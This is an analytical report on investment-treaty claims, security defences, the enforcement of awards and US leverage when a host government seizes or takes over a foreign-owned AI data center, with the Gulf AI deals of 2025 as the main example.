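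A host government cannot easily cancel its treaty promises once a dispute looks likely. Venezuela ended its Dutch treaty in 2008, but a clause protected existing investments for another 15 years, which covered the 2018 occupation. Venezuela also left the ICSID convention in 2012. The tribunal's majority found consent to arbitration in a letter Smurfit had sent in 2011, which accepted arbitration for future disputes. The dissenter thought the letter could not count as consent to arbitrate a dispute that did not yet exist.

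### One data center, three owners

In a hypothetical case, an Emirati company owns a data center building in Abu Dhabi. An American cloud company owns 100,000 chips in it through a British subsidiary, and an American AI developer rents time on them. The US government orders the developer's run halted, but the Emirati government takes control and continues it for three months.

The Emirati building owner has no treaty claim, since investment treaties protect foreign investors. It could ask the government for compensation under Emirati law, but it would be unlikely to sue because the national security adviser controls it. A foreign shareholder in the building company might have its own treaty claim if its home country had a suitable treaty with the UAE. An American shareholder would have no such claim because the United States has no suitable treaty with the UAE.

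The British subsidiary is in the best position. Britain signed an investment treaty with the UAE in 1992, and British treaties of that period usually protect any British company and allow arbitration. The subsidiary could claim for the lost use of its chips, damage to them and perhaps the rental contracts the seizure interrupted. In Starrett's case, the tribunal counted contract rights closely tied to the physical property as part of what Iran had taken. If the government never returned the chips, the claim would grow from three months' rent to their full market value, which could be as much as $4 billion at an assumed $40,000 a chip.

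The American parent could not bring a claim in its own name, because the United States has no investment treaty with the UAE. Its British subsidiary would have to bring the claim and would receive any money first. In Bahrain the parent could sue directly under the US treaty with Bahrain, although a tribunal should not let the two companies recover the same loss twice.

The developer would probably have the weakest claim, even though the run was its own, because it had bought a service from the cloud company and tribunals often refuse to treat an ordinary purchase as an investment. A developer that had helped pay for the site or committed to rent it for many years would have a better argument, but an American developer would still need to be covered by a treaty with the UAE. The developer could sue the cloud company for failing to deliver, but cloud contracts usually excuse failures caused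 by governments. It could also sue over copied weights in the host's courts, or in another country if the host tried to sell the model there.

Oracle and OpenAI would probably have only their contracts to rely on at Stargate UAE, so their protection would depend on the contracts' arbitration clauses, which the companies have not published.

### Money, not the data center

Even an owner with a strong treaty claim is unlikely to get its data center back that way. International law in principle prefers restitution, or restoring what the state took, but tribunals nearly always award money. The Dutch treaty in Smurfit's case allowed the tribunal only to find a breach and set the amount of compensation. Under the US trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea, a tribunal may order property returned, but it must let the state pay compensation instead.

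In exceptional cases, arbitrators have ordered governments to honor their contracts with foreign investors, but these orders have not done much for owners. In 1977 an arbitrator ordered Libya to honor oil concessions it had nationalized from Texaco and a partner company. Libya settled by giving the companies about $152 million worth of crude oil and kept the oil fields.

Tribunals can ask a state to suspend its actions against an investor while a case is pending, but a determined government may ignore them. In the spring of 2009 Perenco's tribunal told Ecuador to stop seizing the company's oil. Ecuador continued, and within weeks Perenco and its partner stopped work and lost the fields. Some arbitration rules allow an emergency arbitrator to decide within days. ICSID's do not, and a government willing to defy the United States might also ignore an emergency arbitrator's order.

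Smurfit filed its claim against Venezuela in December 2018, and the tribunal ruled in August 2024. The award came to about $469 million including costs, of which only $47.3 million was for the business Venezuela had taken over. Most of the rest was for unpaid tax refunds and blocked dividends. Smurfit Westrock, the group's current parent, then said it would pursue Venezuela for the full amount. Winning an award does not guarantee payment, and a host government may also argue that national security excused the seizure.

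## Security defenses and the collection of awards

An owner that proves the host government took its data center may still lose the case. The government can argue that the treaty lets it protect its security, that it was regulating a dangerous activity, that an emergency left it no other choice, or that it was responding to a wrong by the United States. Tribunals have reached opposite conclusions about some of these defenses on nearly identical facts.

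### Who decides what security requires

Many treaties let a state protect its "essential security interests" with measures that would otherwise break the treaty. Some of these exceptions are self-judging, meaning the state decides whether it needs the measure and a tribunal can at most check that the state acted in good faith. Under the others, the tribunal decides whether the state needed the measure.

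The agreements that American owners could use differ on who decides whether a security measure is necessary. The Bahrain treaty covers measures "necessary" to protect security, while the US trade agreement with Singapore covers measures that a state "considers necessary", which makes it self-judging. A footnote in the agreement with South Korea requires a tribunal to find that the exception applies whenever a government invokes it. The United States put self-judging wording into its own model treaty in 2004, so it would have little basis to object if a host used that wording against an American company. British treaties of the 1990s often have no security exception. In the Abu Dhabi example, the cloud company's British subsidiary might therefore have a stronger claim than an American company suing South Korea.

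The main test of the word "necessary" came in cases against Argentina. During its economic collapse in 2001 and 2002, the government ended the peso's link to the dollar and froze gas prices, which wiped out much of the income of American investors in gas companies. Argentina argued that the security exception in its treaty with the United States was self-judging, but the tribunals disagreed and assessed the crisis themselves. In 2005 one tribunal ordered Argentina to pay the energy company CMS $133 million, finding that the crisis had not been bad enough to excuse the measures. A year later another tribunal, ruling on LG&E's claim, excused Argentina for the 17 worst months of the same crisis. In 2010 review committees annulled two more awards against Argentina, worth more than $230 million in total, because of how the tribunals had handled the defense.

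Of the rulings on Argentina's financial crisis, the 2008 decision on a claim by the insurer Continental Casualty is the most useful for a data center. The tribunal asked whether Argentina had a reasonable alternative, found that it had none for most of its measures, and awarded $2.8 million of the more than $100 million claimed. If Bahrain seized a data center, it would have to explain under this test why its ministries could not have used another cloud.

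Self-judging clauses have limits too. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel reviewed Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. Russia relied on a trade rule that lets a state take security measures "which it considers necessary". The panel accepted this defense, but only after checking that a real international emergency existed and that the restrictions had a plausible connection to it.

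### India's satellites and Sweden's 5G ban

Two tribunals reviewed the same Indian security decision under treaties with different wording. In 2005 the commercial arm of India's space agency agreed to lease satellite capacity to Devas, a foreign-backed Indian start-up that planned to sell mobile internet and video services. In 2011 a cabinet committee canceled the deal and reserved the radio frequencies for the armed forces, the railways and other public uses.

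Devas's Mauritian shareholders sued India under a treaty that exempted any action "directed to" the country's essential security interests. In 2016 a majority of the tribunal accepted the security defense for the 60% of the frequencies it attributed to military needs, and held that India had expropriated the rest. Deutsche Telekom, another shareholder, sued under the German treaty, which exempted only measures "to the extent necessary". That tribunal rejected the defense entirely in 2017, partly because the cabinet had mixed military and civilian purposes. The two awards came to about $111 million and $93 million before interest, and India had paid neither by mid-2025.

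Seizing a data center that serves an army, a health ministry and paying customers would raise the same problem of mixed purposes. Under wording like that of the Mauritian treaty, a tribunal could excuse the seizure of the part the army used and order the host to pay for the rest.

The closest pending case on digital infrastructure is Huawei's claim against Sweden. In October 2020 Sweden's telecom regulator barred Huawei equipment from new 5G networks and told phone companies to remove what they had already installed. Huawei says it had invested in Sweden for more than two decades. The 1982 investment treaty between China and Sweden has no general security exception, so Sweden has to rely on broader defenses. The tribunal refused to rule on Sweden's objections separately because they were intertwined with the main dispute, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden's Request To Bifurcate Huawei's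 5G Ban Claim* (2023). The hearing ran from November 25 to December 5, 2024, according to ICSID's *Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. v. Kingdom of Sweden, Procedural Order No. 8* (2024). Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law firm note for potential clients, still listed the case as pending a year and a half later.

### The right to regulate

Even without a security exception, a state does not have to pay for every loss its rules cause. Tribunals generally excuse genuine regulation that serves a public purpose and does not single out foreigners. In January 2026 ICSID published an award rejecting a €90 million claim by a German investor whose buildings on state-owned land China had demolished. The tribunal wrote that it was not a "municipal zoning" authority, according to Law360's *Tribunal Finds Jurisdiction, Rejects German Investor’s 90M Euro Claim Against China* (2026).

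A state may have to pay compensation for a regulation even when it had a good reason to impose it. In June 2026 a Danish court, applying Danish law, ordered the state to pay the network company TDC NET about $12 million for making it remove Huawei equipment, because the removal went beyond ordinary regulation (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*). The Swedish energy company Vattenfall brought a treaty claim for €4.3 billion after Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power in 2011. Germany settled in 2021 and paid Vattenfall €1.425 billion, according to Quinn Emanuel.

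The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects claims to be strongest where a government invokes security selectively, favors a local competitor, or uses regulation to force a transfer of control. A host government that put G42 in charge of an American company's machines could be accused of all three.

### Necessity and countermeasures

Customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, lets a state break an obligation out of necessity. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out strict conditions in 2001:

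- The measure must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger.
- It must not seriously harm an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed, or of the world as a whole.
- The state must not have contributed to the emergency.

A state that meets all of these may still owe compensation for the damage.

Countermeasures are otherwise illegal steps that a state may take to make another state stop breaking international law. They must be proportionate and as reversible as possible. Mexico tried this defense after its 2002 tax on soft drinks made with corn syrup hurt American producers. It argued that the United States had broken its promises on sugar imports. Mexico lost all three resulting cases and had to pay about $170 million. One tribunal accepted that countermeasures could in principle defeat an investor's claim but found Mexico's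 tax disproportionate. The other two held that a state could not set aside an investor's own rights because of what the investor's home government had done.

### Two motives for taking the site

A host might seize a data center to continue a run that Washington had halted, or to make a run safe if the host considered it dangerous. The defenses work very differently in the two cases.

| Defense | Continuing a halted run | Making a dangerous run safe |
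|---|---|---|
| Self-judging security exception | Strong if the state relies on the site | Strong |
| Exception for "necessary" measures | Weak if other computing is available | Fairly strong while the danger lasts |
| Right to regulate | Very weak | Strong for stopping a run, weak for using the site |
| Customary necessity | Very weak | Possible, but hard to prove |
| Countermeasures | Weak | Usually irrelevant |

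A host that wants to continue the run should rely on a self-judging exception if it has one. Its case would be credible if the run kept air defenses or hospitals working, and much less credible if the run was training a commercial model. A defense of necessity under customary law would probably fail, because the host would have to show that continuing the run did not seriously harm the interest that the halt order protected, and Washington would have said that the run threatened American security, and perhaps everyone's. To justify its actions as countermeasures, the host would first have to prove that the halt order was illegal, but the nationality principle gives the United States a sound basis for giving orders to an American company. Even if the host proved this, nobody could fully undo the training of a model once copies had spread.

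The right to regulate is the most natural defense for a host that fears the run, because stopping dangerous activities is an ordinary job of government. But a government can stop a run by cutting the power or ordering a shutdown, so a tribunal would ask why it also needed to take the site. The government might have a good reason if the operator refused to obey, or if officials had to secure the weights before someone copied them, but that reason would no longer apply once the machines were off and the weights secure. A host that then used the chips for its own work would owe compensation for that use.

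The host would also need evidence of the danger. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on a dam project with Czechoslovakia, fearing damage to its drinking water and wildlife. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1997 that protecting these was an essential interest, but it rejected Hungary's plea of necessity because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. A tribunal could likewise find the danger from an AI model too uncertain, unless the model had already caused harm or tests had shown a specific dangerous ability.

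### What a halt order does to the owner's claim

A US halt order does not take away the owner's treaty rights. The owner is a private company, and obeying its home government does not make it responsible for that government's conduct, as two of the Mexican tribunals reasoned. The order matters more for the size of the award, because of the host's argument about idle chips.

The operator's response to the order could reduce the award further, because tribunals cut damages when an investor has contributed to its own loss. If the host had lawfully ordered the operator to preserve a checkpoint and the operator wiped it on Washington's instructions, the host would ask for such a cut. The operator could reply that it had no choice, but no well-known award settles whether a home government's order excuses the operator.

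The order would also affect the host's credibility. If the host had stopped the run, it could cite Washington's judgment that the run was dangerous, and the owner would struggle to call the host's action arbitrary. A host that had continued the run would have to argue that it was protecting public safety, even though the owner's own government had judged the run dangerous.

Washington might also trade away the owner's claim if the data center were central to a dispute between the two governments. In 1981, as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran, the US government ended American companies' lawsuits against Iran in US courts and sent their claims to the Iran-US Claims Tribunal.

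### How often governments pay

ICSID (2024) has published the most detailed figures on payment. It examined 253 awards of damages or legal costs issued by the end of 2021 and found information on 231, of which 151 awarded damages. The losing side paid voluntarily or settled in 66% of those 151 cases, and the winner went to court to collect in 31%.

The better-known figure of 90% leaves out 40 awards whose outcome was unknown or unsettled. Of the remaining 111, about 100 ended in payment or settlement, eight winners collected through the courts, and three failed to collect. If none of the winners of the other 40 collected, the share of awards satisfied would be about 72%, not 97%.

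The study also counts an award as satisfied if the winner accepted part of the money. It leaves out annulled awards and awards from outside ICSID, such as the largest one against Russia, and its data end just before the invasion of Ukraine. Most of its cases probably did not come from a confrontation between the host and the investor's home government. A seizure to defy a halt order would involve such a confrontation, so the resulting awards could easily be paid less often than those in the study.

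Nikos Lavranos, a law professor who tracks unpaid awards, finds less compliance among the states that investors sue most. Lavranos (2023) counted $60.1 billion in unpaid awards against Russia, $7.1 billion against Venezuela and $1.3 billion against Spain. The 2024 ranking of non-compliant states, which also considers the number of unpaid awards, put Spain first, followed by Venezuela, Russia, Mexico and Argentina, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Spain Tops the Ranking as the Most Non-compliant State*. Lavranos counts an award as unpaid even if the state is still trying to have it annulled, so some of these states may eventually pay. By September 2026 Spain had 25 unpaid awards worth more than $2 billion, according to LegalToday's *España lidera el ranking de laudos impagados con 25 casos* (2026).

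Spain, a rich democracy with good courts, shows that a government can refuse to pay awards for years without becoming an outcast. Most of its unpaid awards went to European investors whose solar and wind subsidies it cut, and paying awards to investors from other member states conflicts with EU law. An American owner suing Spain would not face that obstacle.

If a state does not pay an award, the winner has to find the state's property abroad. Courts in ICSID member countries must treat an ICSID award like a final judgment of their own, and they may not review its merits. Awards from other tribunals usually fall under the New York Convention of 1958, which lets courts refuse enforcement on a few grounds, including public policy. Under either system, creditors can generally seize only commercial property, which usually excludes embassies, warships and central bank reserves. Gulf governments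 own far more commercial property abroad than most states, but often through separate companies and funds that courts may not treat as part of the state.

Owners who want money quickly sometimes sell their awards to specialist funds at a discount. On November 2, 2026, the English Court of Appeal barred such sales of ICSID awards without the state's consent, ruling that two investors could not transfer a €30 million award against Spain to a fund, according to WilmerHale's *Court of Appeal Rules that ICSID Awards Cannot be Assigned or Enforced* (2026). The firm notes that courts in some other countries have been more flexible.

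### Sedelmayer, Yukos and Crystallex

Franz Sedelmayer, a German businessman who trained and equipped the St. Petersburg police, lost his company's premises to the Russian state in the mid-1990s after a presidential decree. In 1998 a tribunal awarded him $2.35 million plus interest. He spent more than a decade in courts in several countries, looking for Russian property that was commercial and within reach, including buildings in Germany and Sweden. He recovered only part of the award, according to Quinn Emanuel. Russia had time to hide assets or reclassify them as official.

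The former majority shareholders of Yukos, the oil company that Russia broke up after 2003, won $50 billion in 2014, after the tribunal cut their damages by a quarter because of their own conduct. A Dutch court set the awards aside in 2016, an appeal court restored them in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025. By then interest had raised the debt above $65 billion, and the shareholders had collected very little. Jus Mundi's *2025 Arbitration Year in Review* (2026) describes Dutch courts as divided over immunity and the seizure of state assets in cases involving Russia.

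Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, did better because Venezuela owned valuable assets in the United States. Venezuela canceled its gold-mining contract in 2011, and in 2016 a tribunal awarded the company about $1.2 billion plus interest. Venezuela paid several hundred million dollars in 2018 and then stopped. That year an American judge found that Venezuela controlled its state oil company so closely that Crystallex could pursue the American shares through which the oil company controlled the refiner Citgo. In November 2025, nearly 15 years after the contract ended, the court approved a $5.9 billion sale of Citgo's parent company to satisfy Crystallex and other creditors, subject to appeals and a US Treasury license. In September 2026 Russia and Venezuela still ranked just behind Spain for unpaid awards, according to Economía Digital's *España lidera el ranking mundial de laudos internacionales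 impagados* (2026).

A host that controls its data center company as closely as the Emirati security adviser controls G42 might likewise expose that company's foreign assets.

### What an award is worth on the day of the seizure

The earlier example of 100,000 chips held for 90 days gives a loss of about $650 million at a rent of $3 per chip per hour. Assume that a tribunal awards that sum and that there is a 70% chance the host pays it, ten years after the seizure. Ten years is realistic, since the Tethyan mining company settled a $6 billion award after a decade of proceedings, according to Chambers' *ICSID Award Enforcement Risk*. The 70% is close to the lower bound from the ICSID study.

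Money that arrives in ten years is worth less than money today, so the award has to be discounted. If the owner could earn 8% a year elsewhere, the discount factor is 1.08 to the tenth power, or about 2.16, and the award is worth $650 million × 0.7 ÷ 2.16, or about $211 million. Tribunals usually add interest, which would raise that value, but the chance of losing lowers it. In ICSID's 2026 fiscal year, tribunals awarded investors nothing in 70% of the cases they decided, according to Економічна правда's *ICSID-2026*. An owner whose property was physically seized without payment has a much stronger case than average, so the last row of the table assumes a 60% chance of winning. The discount rate for the host's cost is 5%, roughly what a wealthy government might pay to borrow.

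| Assumptions, added one at a time | Value to the owner | Expected cost to the host |
|---|---|---|
| $650 million award, no interest, 70% chance of payment | $211 million | $279 million |
| Interest at 5% a year | $343 million | $455 million |
| 60% chance that the owner wins | $206 million | $273 million |

On these figures, the owner's claim is worth about a third of its loss. In the last two rows, delay saves the host nothing because interest offsets the fall in the debt's present value. The host's expected cost is lower only because it might win or never pay. A host that intended to comply with any award should expect a cost of $390 million.

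Renting the same computing would cost the host $650 million, so a seizure with an expected cost of $273 million would pay for itself if the machines had at least a 42% chance of working. Those odds seem achievable for running finished models but doubtful for a large training run with months left.

A host stands to gain most from a seizure when a training run is almost finished. A week of rent on 100,000 chips is about $50 million, and the host's expected cost at the same odds would be about $21 million. If the run had lasted a year, the host could end up with a copy of a model that took $2.6 billion of computing to train, while the chip owner's award would cover only the week's rent.

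## Why a host government might hold back

An arbitral award is probably one of the weaker deterrents to a host government considering the seizure of an American data center. Payment would be years away, and the sum might be less than the government would have paid to rent the machines. A wealthy government would worry more about losing future chip shipments, its investments in the United States and, in some regions, American military protection.

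### The obsolescing bargain

In his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, the American economist Raymond Vernon described how foreign investors lose power over governments, a theory he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries, and the host needs its money and skills, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has built a mine and a smelter, it cannot move them. If the mine earns more than either side expected, the government starts to resent the terms. Local engineers meanwhile learn the business, and the government needs the company less. It raises taxes, then demands a share of the ownership, and may finally expropriate the mine.

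The obsolescing bargain theory fits the oil and mining nationalizations of the 1970s well and other industries less well, according to Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. Even in mining, some companies protected themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott recovered nearly the full value of its investment because it had built alliances inside and outside the country. Anaconda, another American company, had no allies in Chile and got nothing.

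Bargains in manufacturing have lasted longer. In a 1987 study, the management scholar Stephen Kobrin measured a foreign company's bargaining success by how much of its subsidiary it still owned. He found little sign that manufacturers had lost ground, particularly in high technology. The Mexican government had the most power over foreign carmakers before they entered, because they wanted access to its market. Afterward they built ties with local suppliers and dealers, and Mexico wanted the new technology they kept promising. Eden and colleagues conclude that a company can preserve its bargain if it supplies a steady stream of new investment that the host cannot get elsewhere.

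### How often governments expropriate

Kobrin also made the standard early count of expropriations, finding 511 in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976. They affected about 1,500 companies, or roughly one foreign-owned company in twenty. The number peaked in 1975 and fell steeply. Minor (1994), in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, found that the decline continued and predicted that expropriation was unlikely to return soon. But expropriation became more common again from the mid-1990s, though less so than in the 1970s. Mines and oil fields were the most frequent targets, and governments took more of them when prices were high.

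*How Political Risk Influences FDI Destinations for MNEs* (Burzo, 2024) cites a longer count by the political scientists Jane Esberg and Rebecca Perlman, who found more than 700 takings by over half the world's countries between 1960 and 2014, or about 13 a year. *Covert Confiscation* (Esberg and Perlman, 2023) found that governments that answer to a strong legislature or electorate were less likely to seize property openly, but nearly as likely to take it covertly, through a forced sale or a contract renegotiated under pressure. In 2012, for example, Kyrgyzstan's parliament blocked the nationalization of a gold mine but later allowed steps toward a renegotiation that would give the state a larger share. A democracy that wanted control of a data center might press the operator to accept a local partner.

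The Gulf states have a record of gradual, negotiated takeovers. Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners of the oil company Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980, and they continued to work with it. Abu Dhabi took 60% of its main oil concessions in the 1970s and left Western companies with the rest. Both governments wanted the companies' expertise and access to buyers. But neither was trying to finish something in a few weeks, and a halt order would leave no time for a gradual takeover.

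*Crisis and contract breach* (Jensen, Johnston and colleagues, 2019) studied reported expropriations between 1971 and 2006 and found fewer during economic crises, when governments are most anxious to keep investors and lenders. Governments that were borrowing from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank also expropriated less. The paper also examined 34 disputes over projects that the World Bank's insurance arm had covered. In most of them, the government backed down because it worried about its reputation or because lenders or powerful states pressed it to. All 34 disputes ended without an insurance claim, so they cannot show how often pressure fails. The study's crises were financial, and a government may care less about investors in a security crisis. The rich Gulf states also do not depend on the IMF or the World Bank for loans.

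A seizure can hurt a government's reputation with investors for years. Jensen and colleagues describe how the Philippine government expropriated a new airport terminal in Manila from the German company Fraport in the early 2000s. The terminal stood unused for years. In 2013, when the government sought foreign money for a $12 billion infrastructure program, investors still remembered the case.

But companies may pay less attention to legal disputes than scholars assume. Burzo interviewed 25 people in Europe and Canada who advise on or influence foreign investment, and more than 70% said that multinationals do not consider investor-state disputes relevant. Companies would be much more likely to notice police at a well-known AI campus, since the few companies that can build one all know each other. Lenders notice seizures too. Among dozens of developing countries between 1996 and 2016, Moody's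 and Standard & Poor's gave lower credit ratings to those that had expropriated foreign investors, and outright takings hurt ratings much more than indirect ones. A host therefore has a financial reason to prefer a temporary administrator to nationalization.

### Why a data center is a poor hostage

A data center fits the first part of Vernon's argument well. The operator cannot move the building, its power supply or its cooling plant, and moving the chips would take weeks and require the host's cooperation. Local engineers learn to run the site, as G42's engineers have done by training their own models.

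Unlike the ore in a seized copper mine, the AI chips in a seized data center lose value while the government learns to operate the site, because newer chips do much more work with the same electricity. If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year, a seized site with 4% of it would have 1% after two years, even if no chip failed.

Replacement chips come from American companies such as Nvidia and need American export licenses. Suppose a Gulf government seized 100,000 chips and lost an allowance of 100,000 new ones a year, the figure in the reported agreements on Stargate UAE. After one year the country would have 100,000 aging chips, compared with 200,000 chips without the seizure. After four years it would have 100,000, compared with 500,000. The government would save the price of the new chips, but if it wanted computing power more than money, it would be worse off within a year.

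Chinese chips, the obvious substitute for American ones, are not yet a good replacement. Chinese technology companies train models in foreign data centers, in Malaysia for example, to get around American limits on chip exports (Deutscher 2026, *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*). They would have less reason to do so if China made enough comparable chips.

The United States has less leverage over a host government once expansion stops. A government that expects more chip shipments has a strong reason not to seize a data center, but after the last shipment it has only repairs and updates to lose. The operator's best protection is therefore an unfinished campus, such as the one in Abu Dhabi, where the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are a small part of the 5 gigawatts planned. This protection is much weaker when the host wants to finish one training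 run, which may need only a few more weeks on chips already on site.

### What a host would lose

| Possible loss | How it would happen | When the host would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| New chips, parts and updates | Washington refuses export licenses | Weeks to years |
| American cloud and AI services | Washington orders companies to stop serving the government, or they leave | Days |
| Assets in the United States | The president freezes them | The same day |
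| Military protection | Washington delays weapons or withdraws forces | Days in a war, otherwise years |
| Future investment | Companies build elsewhere | Years |

Some hosts would lose much more than others. Abu Dhabi's largest sovereign wealth fund manages around a trillion dollars and aims to keep about half of it in North America. The UAE also hosts American troops and relies on American-made interceptors against Iranian missiles. A government in Abu Dhabi would therefore risk those investments and part of its air defense for one run. Malaysia has far fewer assets in the United States and no American bases.

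In an earlier draft of their study, Esberg and Perlman (2021) also argue that seizure can damage the business itself, because governments often run technically complex industries less well than the companies they took them from. Failure rates on 100,000 chips suggest that this damage could reach a large training run within days.

Washington could also go further than delaying an arms shipment and try to overthrow the host government. In *Causes of Foreign-Imposed Regime Change*, Villa, Arnon and Reiter propose that during the Cold War Washington treated expropriation as a signal that a government might be changing sides, which made an American attempt to overthrow it more likely. Iran fits this idea, since the CIA helped overthrow its government two years after it nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. But governments that expropriate often alarm Washington for other reasons too, so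 the effect of expropriation is hard to isolate. A Gulf ruler who brought Chinese engineers into a seized American data center would send a similar signal.

### American reprisals

The United States can retaliate most quickly by freezing assets. A 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and block a foreign government's property in the United States. President Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets ten days after students seized the U.S. embassy in Tehran in 1979. A freeze can cover central bank reserves, which a company with an arbitral award usually cannot seize.

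Asset freezes have been better at winning compensation than at reversing a seizure. The United States, Britain and France froze Egyptian assets within days of the Suez Canal's nationalization in 1956. Egypt kept the canal and agreed two years later to compensate the shareholders. Frozen Iranian money helped free the hostages and pay American companies' claims, but those companies did not get their Iranian businesses back.

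Denying exports would be slower but more closely related to the seizure. The Commerce Department could refuse new licenses for the whole country, or put the company running the seized site on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that requires suppliers to get a license before selling the company American technology. Chip supplies can tighten quickly. After Commerce imposed new restrictions on overseas AI facilities in November 2026 to target their use by Chinese companies, at least two chipmakers suspended some shipments, according to a Financial Times report cited by Deutscher.

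Older American laws cut off aid after expropriation. The best known is the Hickenlooper Amendment, which Congress passed in 1962 and which is now part of the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions against furnishing assistance*. It requires the president to suspend aid to any government that has "seized ownership or control" of property at least half owned by Americans, wording that would cover a temporary administration. The host government has up to six months to take appropriate steps, such as arbitration or compensation, so one that used a data center for 90 days and then paid for it would probably avoid the suspension. The president can also waive the penalty in the national interest. Washington suspended aid to Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, in 1963 after its government took over American oil companies' property, but presidents have rarely used the law since.

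In 1994 Congress added a second ban on aid, which applies if, within three years of a claim, the government has not returned the property, paid for it, offered a fair domestic procedure for compensation or agreed to arbitration. Under the U.S. Code, though, the three years begin for an authoritarian government only when a democratically elected one replaces it, so a Gulf monarchy could seize a data center without ever reaching the deadline. A third law, in the U.S. Code's *Expropriation of United States property; loan restrictions*, requires American directors at the World Bank to vote against loans to countries that seize American property. The United States has about a sixth of the votes there, so it normally cannot block a loan alone.

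These aid laws might deter a poor country that wanted to take over a small cloud site. They would hardly affect the UAE or Saudi Arabia, which lend and invest abroad and buy American weapons with their own money.

Published strategy papers, including *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also discuss sabotage and military strikes against other countries' AI projects.

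Using any of these tools would also hurt the United States. Gulf funds own shares in American AI companies, and the Emirati fund MGX is one of the original investors in OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States. American forces need Gulf bases. If Washington froze one ally's savings, other allies might move theirs. The Reagan administration softened its penalties against Dresser France within two weeks, so a host might reasonably expect harsh punishment at first and negotiations the next month.

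### The 2025 deals with the Gulf

President Trump announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE during a visit to the region in May 2025. The public terms appear mostly in White House fact sheets. The UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. The Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the Emirati data centers and sell cloud services from them.

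Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November 2025, when the two governments also signed a defense agreement and an AI partnership. The Saudi company DataVolt planned to put $20 billion into American data centers and energy projects. Also in November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

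The published summaries contain no promise by either Gulf government not to seize an American-run data center, and no procedure for a halt order. Unpublished license conditions or contracts may cover both. The promises about diversion would apply if chips went to China, but it is unclear whether they would apply if the chips stayed in place under a new manager. The UAE's promised investments in the United States offer some indirect protection, because they would add to the property Washington could freeze.

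In a written agreement, the host could promise not to enter the site or obstruct the operator if Washington ordered a halt, and Washington could promise to consult first and to provide other computing for essential services. The United States has no investment treaty with either country, so this would give American owners much clearer protection than they have now, especially if they could take a breach to arbitration. A determined host could still break its promise, but it would be harder for it to claim that it had acted lawfully, and easier for Washington to win support for reprisals.

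### Data embassies

Some governments have gone further and given foreign data centers protection like an embassy's. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host's officials may not enter an embassy without permission, and its premises and property are immune from search and requisition. Estonia wanted similar protection for copies of its population register, land records and other state databases, so that it could keep governing if Russia occupied the country or a cyberattack destroyed its systems. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg, which gave Estonia space in a government-run data center. Luxembourg's officials may not enter that space without Estonia's consent, and the agreement grants the same immunity from requisition that an embassy has. The agreement is the clearest published text that forbids a host government to seize computing on its territory.

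However, it protects a few racks of a friendly government's backup data, which Luxembourg has no reason to want. An AI campus worth billions of dollars, run by companies and partly serving the host's own ministries, would be very different.

Gulf governments have adopted or proposed similar arrangements for business. Under a law Bahrain passed in 2018, foreign customers' data in Bahraini data centers can remain subject to the law of the customer's country. In February 2025 the UAE and France mentioned "virtual data embassies" in a joint AI plan. Two months later Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would allow foreign governments to run data centers in the kingdom under their own laws. The draft would also extend foreign law to sites run by private operators and to individual customers' data.

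These proposals are mainly meant to reassure customers that the host will not read their data, but they could also matter for a halt order. If American law governed a Saudi site by agreement, the Saudi government would have accepted in advance that Washington could order a run there to stop. If the agreement also copied the rule that protects embassies, a seizure would be harder to excuse, because international law does not allow a state to violate diplomatic premises even as a countermeasure. No court has decided whether a data embassy would count as diplomatic premises.

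Iran's revolutionary government supported the occupation of the American embassy in 1979 and ignored an order from the International Court of Justice to release the hostages. Embassy status for a data center therefore mainly makes a seizure more politically damaging. A host that grants this status would also give up control of computing that it may have paid for.

### Who holds the leverage

American experts disagree about which side gains power when American companies build data centers abroad. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, published in August 2026 by Brookings, a Washington research institute, takes the more worried view. It warns that host states "may acquire structural leverage" over American decisions if much of America's AI computing depends on foreign sites. Hosts could use that leverage in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis, and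 moving the computing elsewhere would be slow and expensive. The paper compares the danger, with reservations, to the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, and warns that Washington might have to promise to defend the sites.

The paper sets out questions for a nine-month project with funding from Google's charitable arm and does not estimate how likely a seizure is. The researchers do not reject foreign sites. They argue that the risk depends on the type of computing, who operates it and how closely the host's interests match Washington's. For example, running finished models near foreign users puts less at risk than training new ones abroad.

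Supporters of the Gulf deals expect host countries' dependence on American technology to work in America's favor. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has argued that countries that build on American chips and software will stay close to the United States, and that refusing to sell to them would help Huawei. The research on manufacturing supports part of this argument, since companies kept the terms they had negotiated where host governments wanted a continuing supply of technology.

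The two views apply to different periods. The host can send police today, while Washington's control over chips gives it more leverage as months and years pass. In a dispute over a training run with two weeks left, the host's advantage takes effect first.

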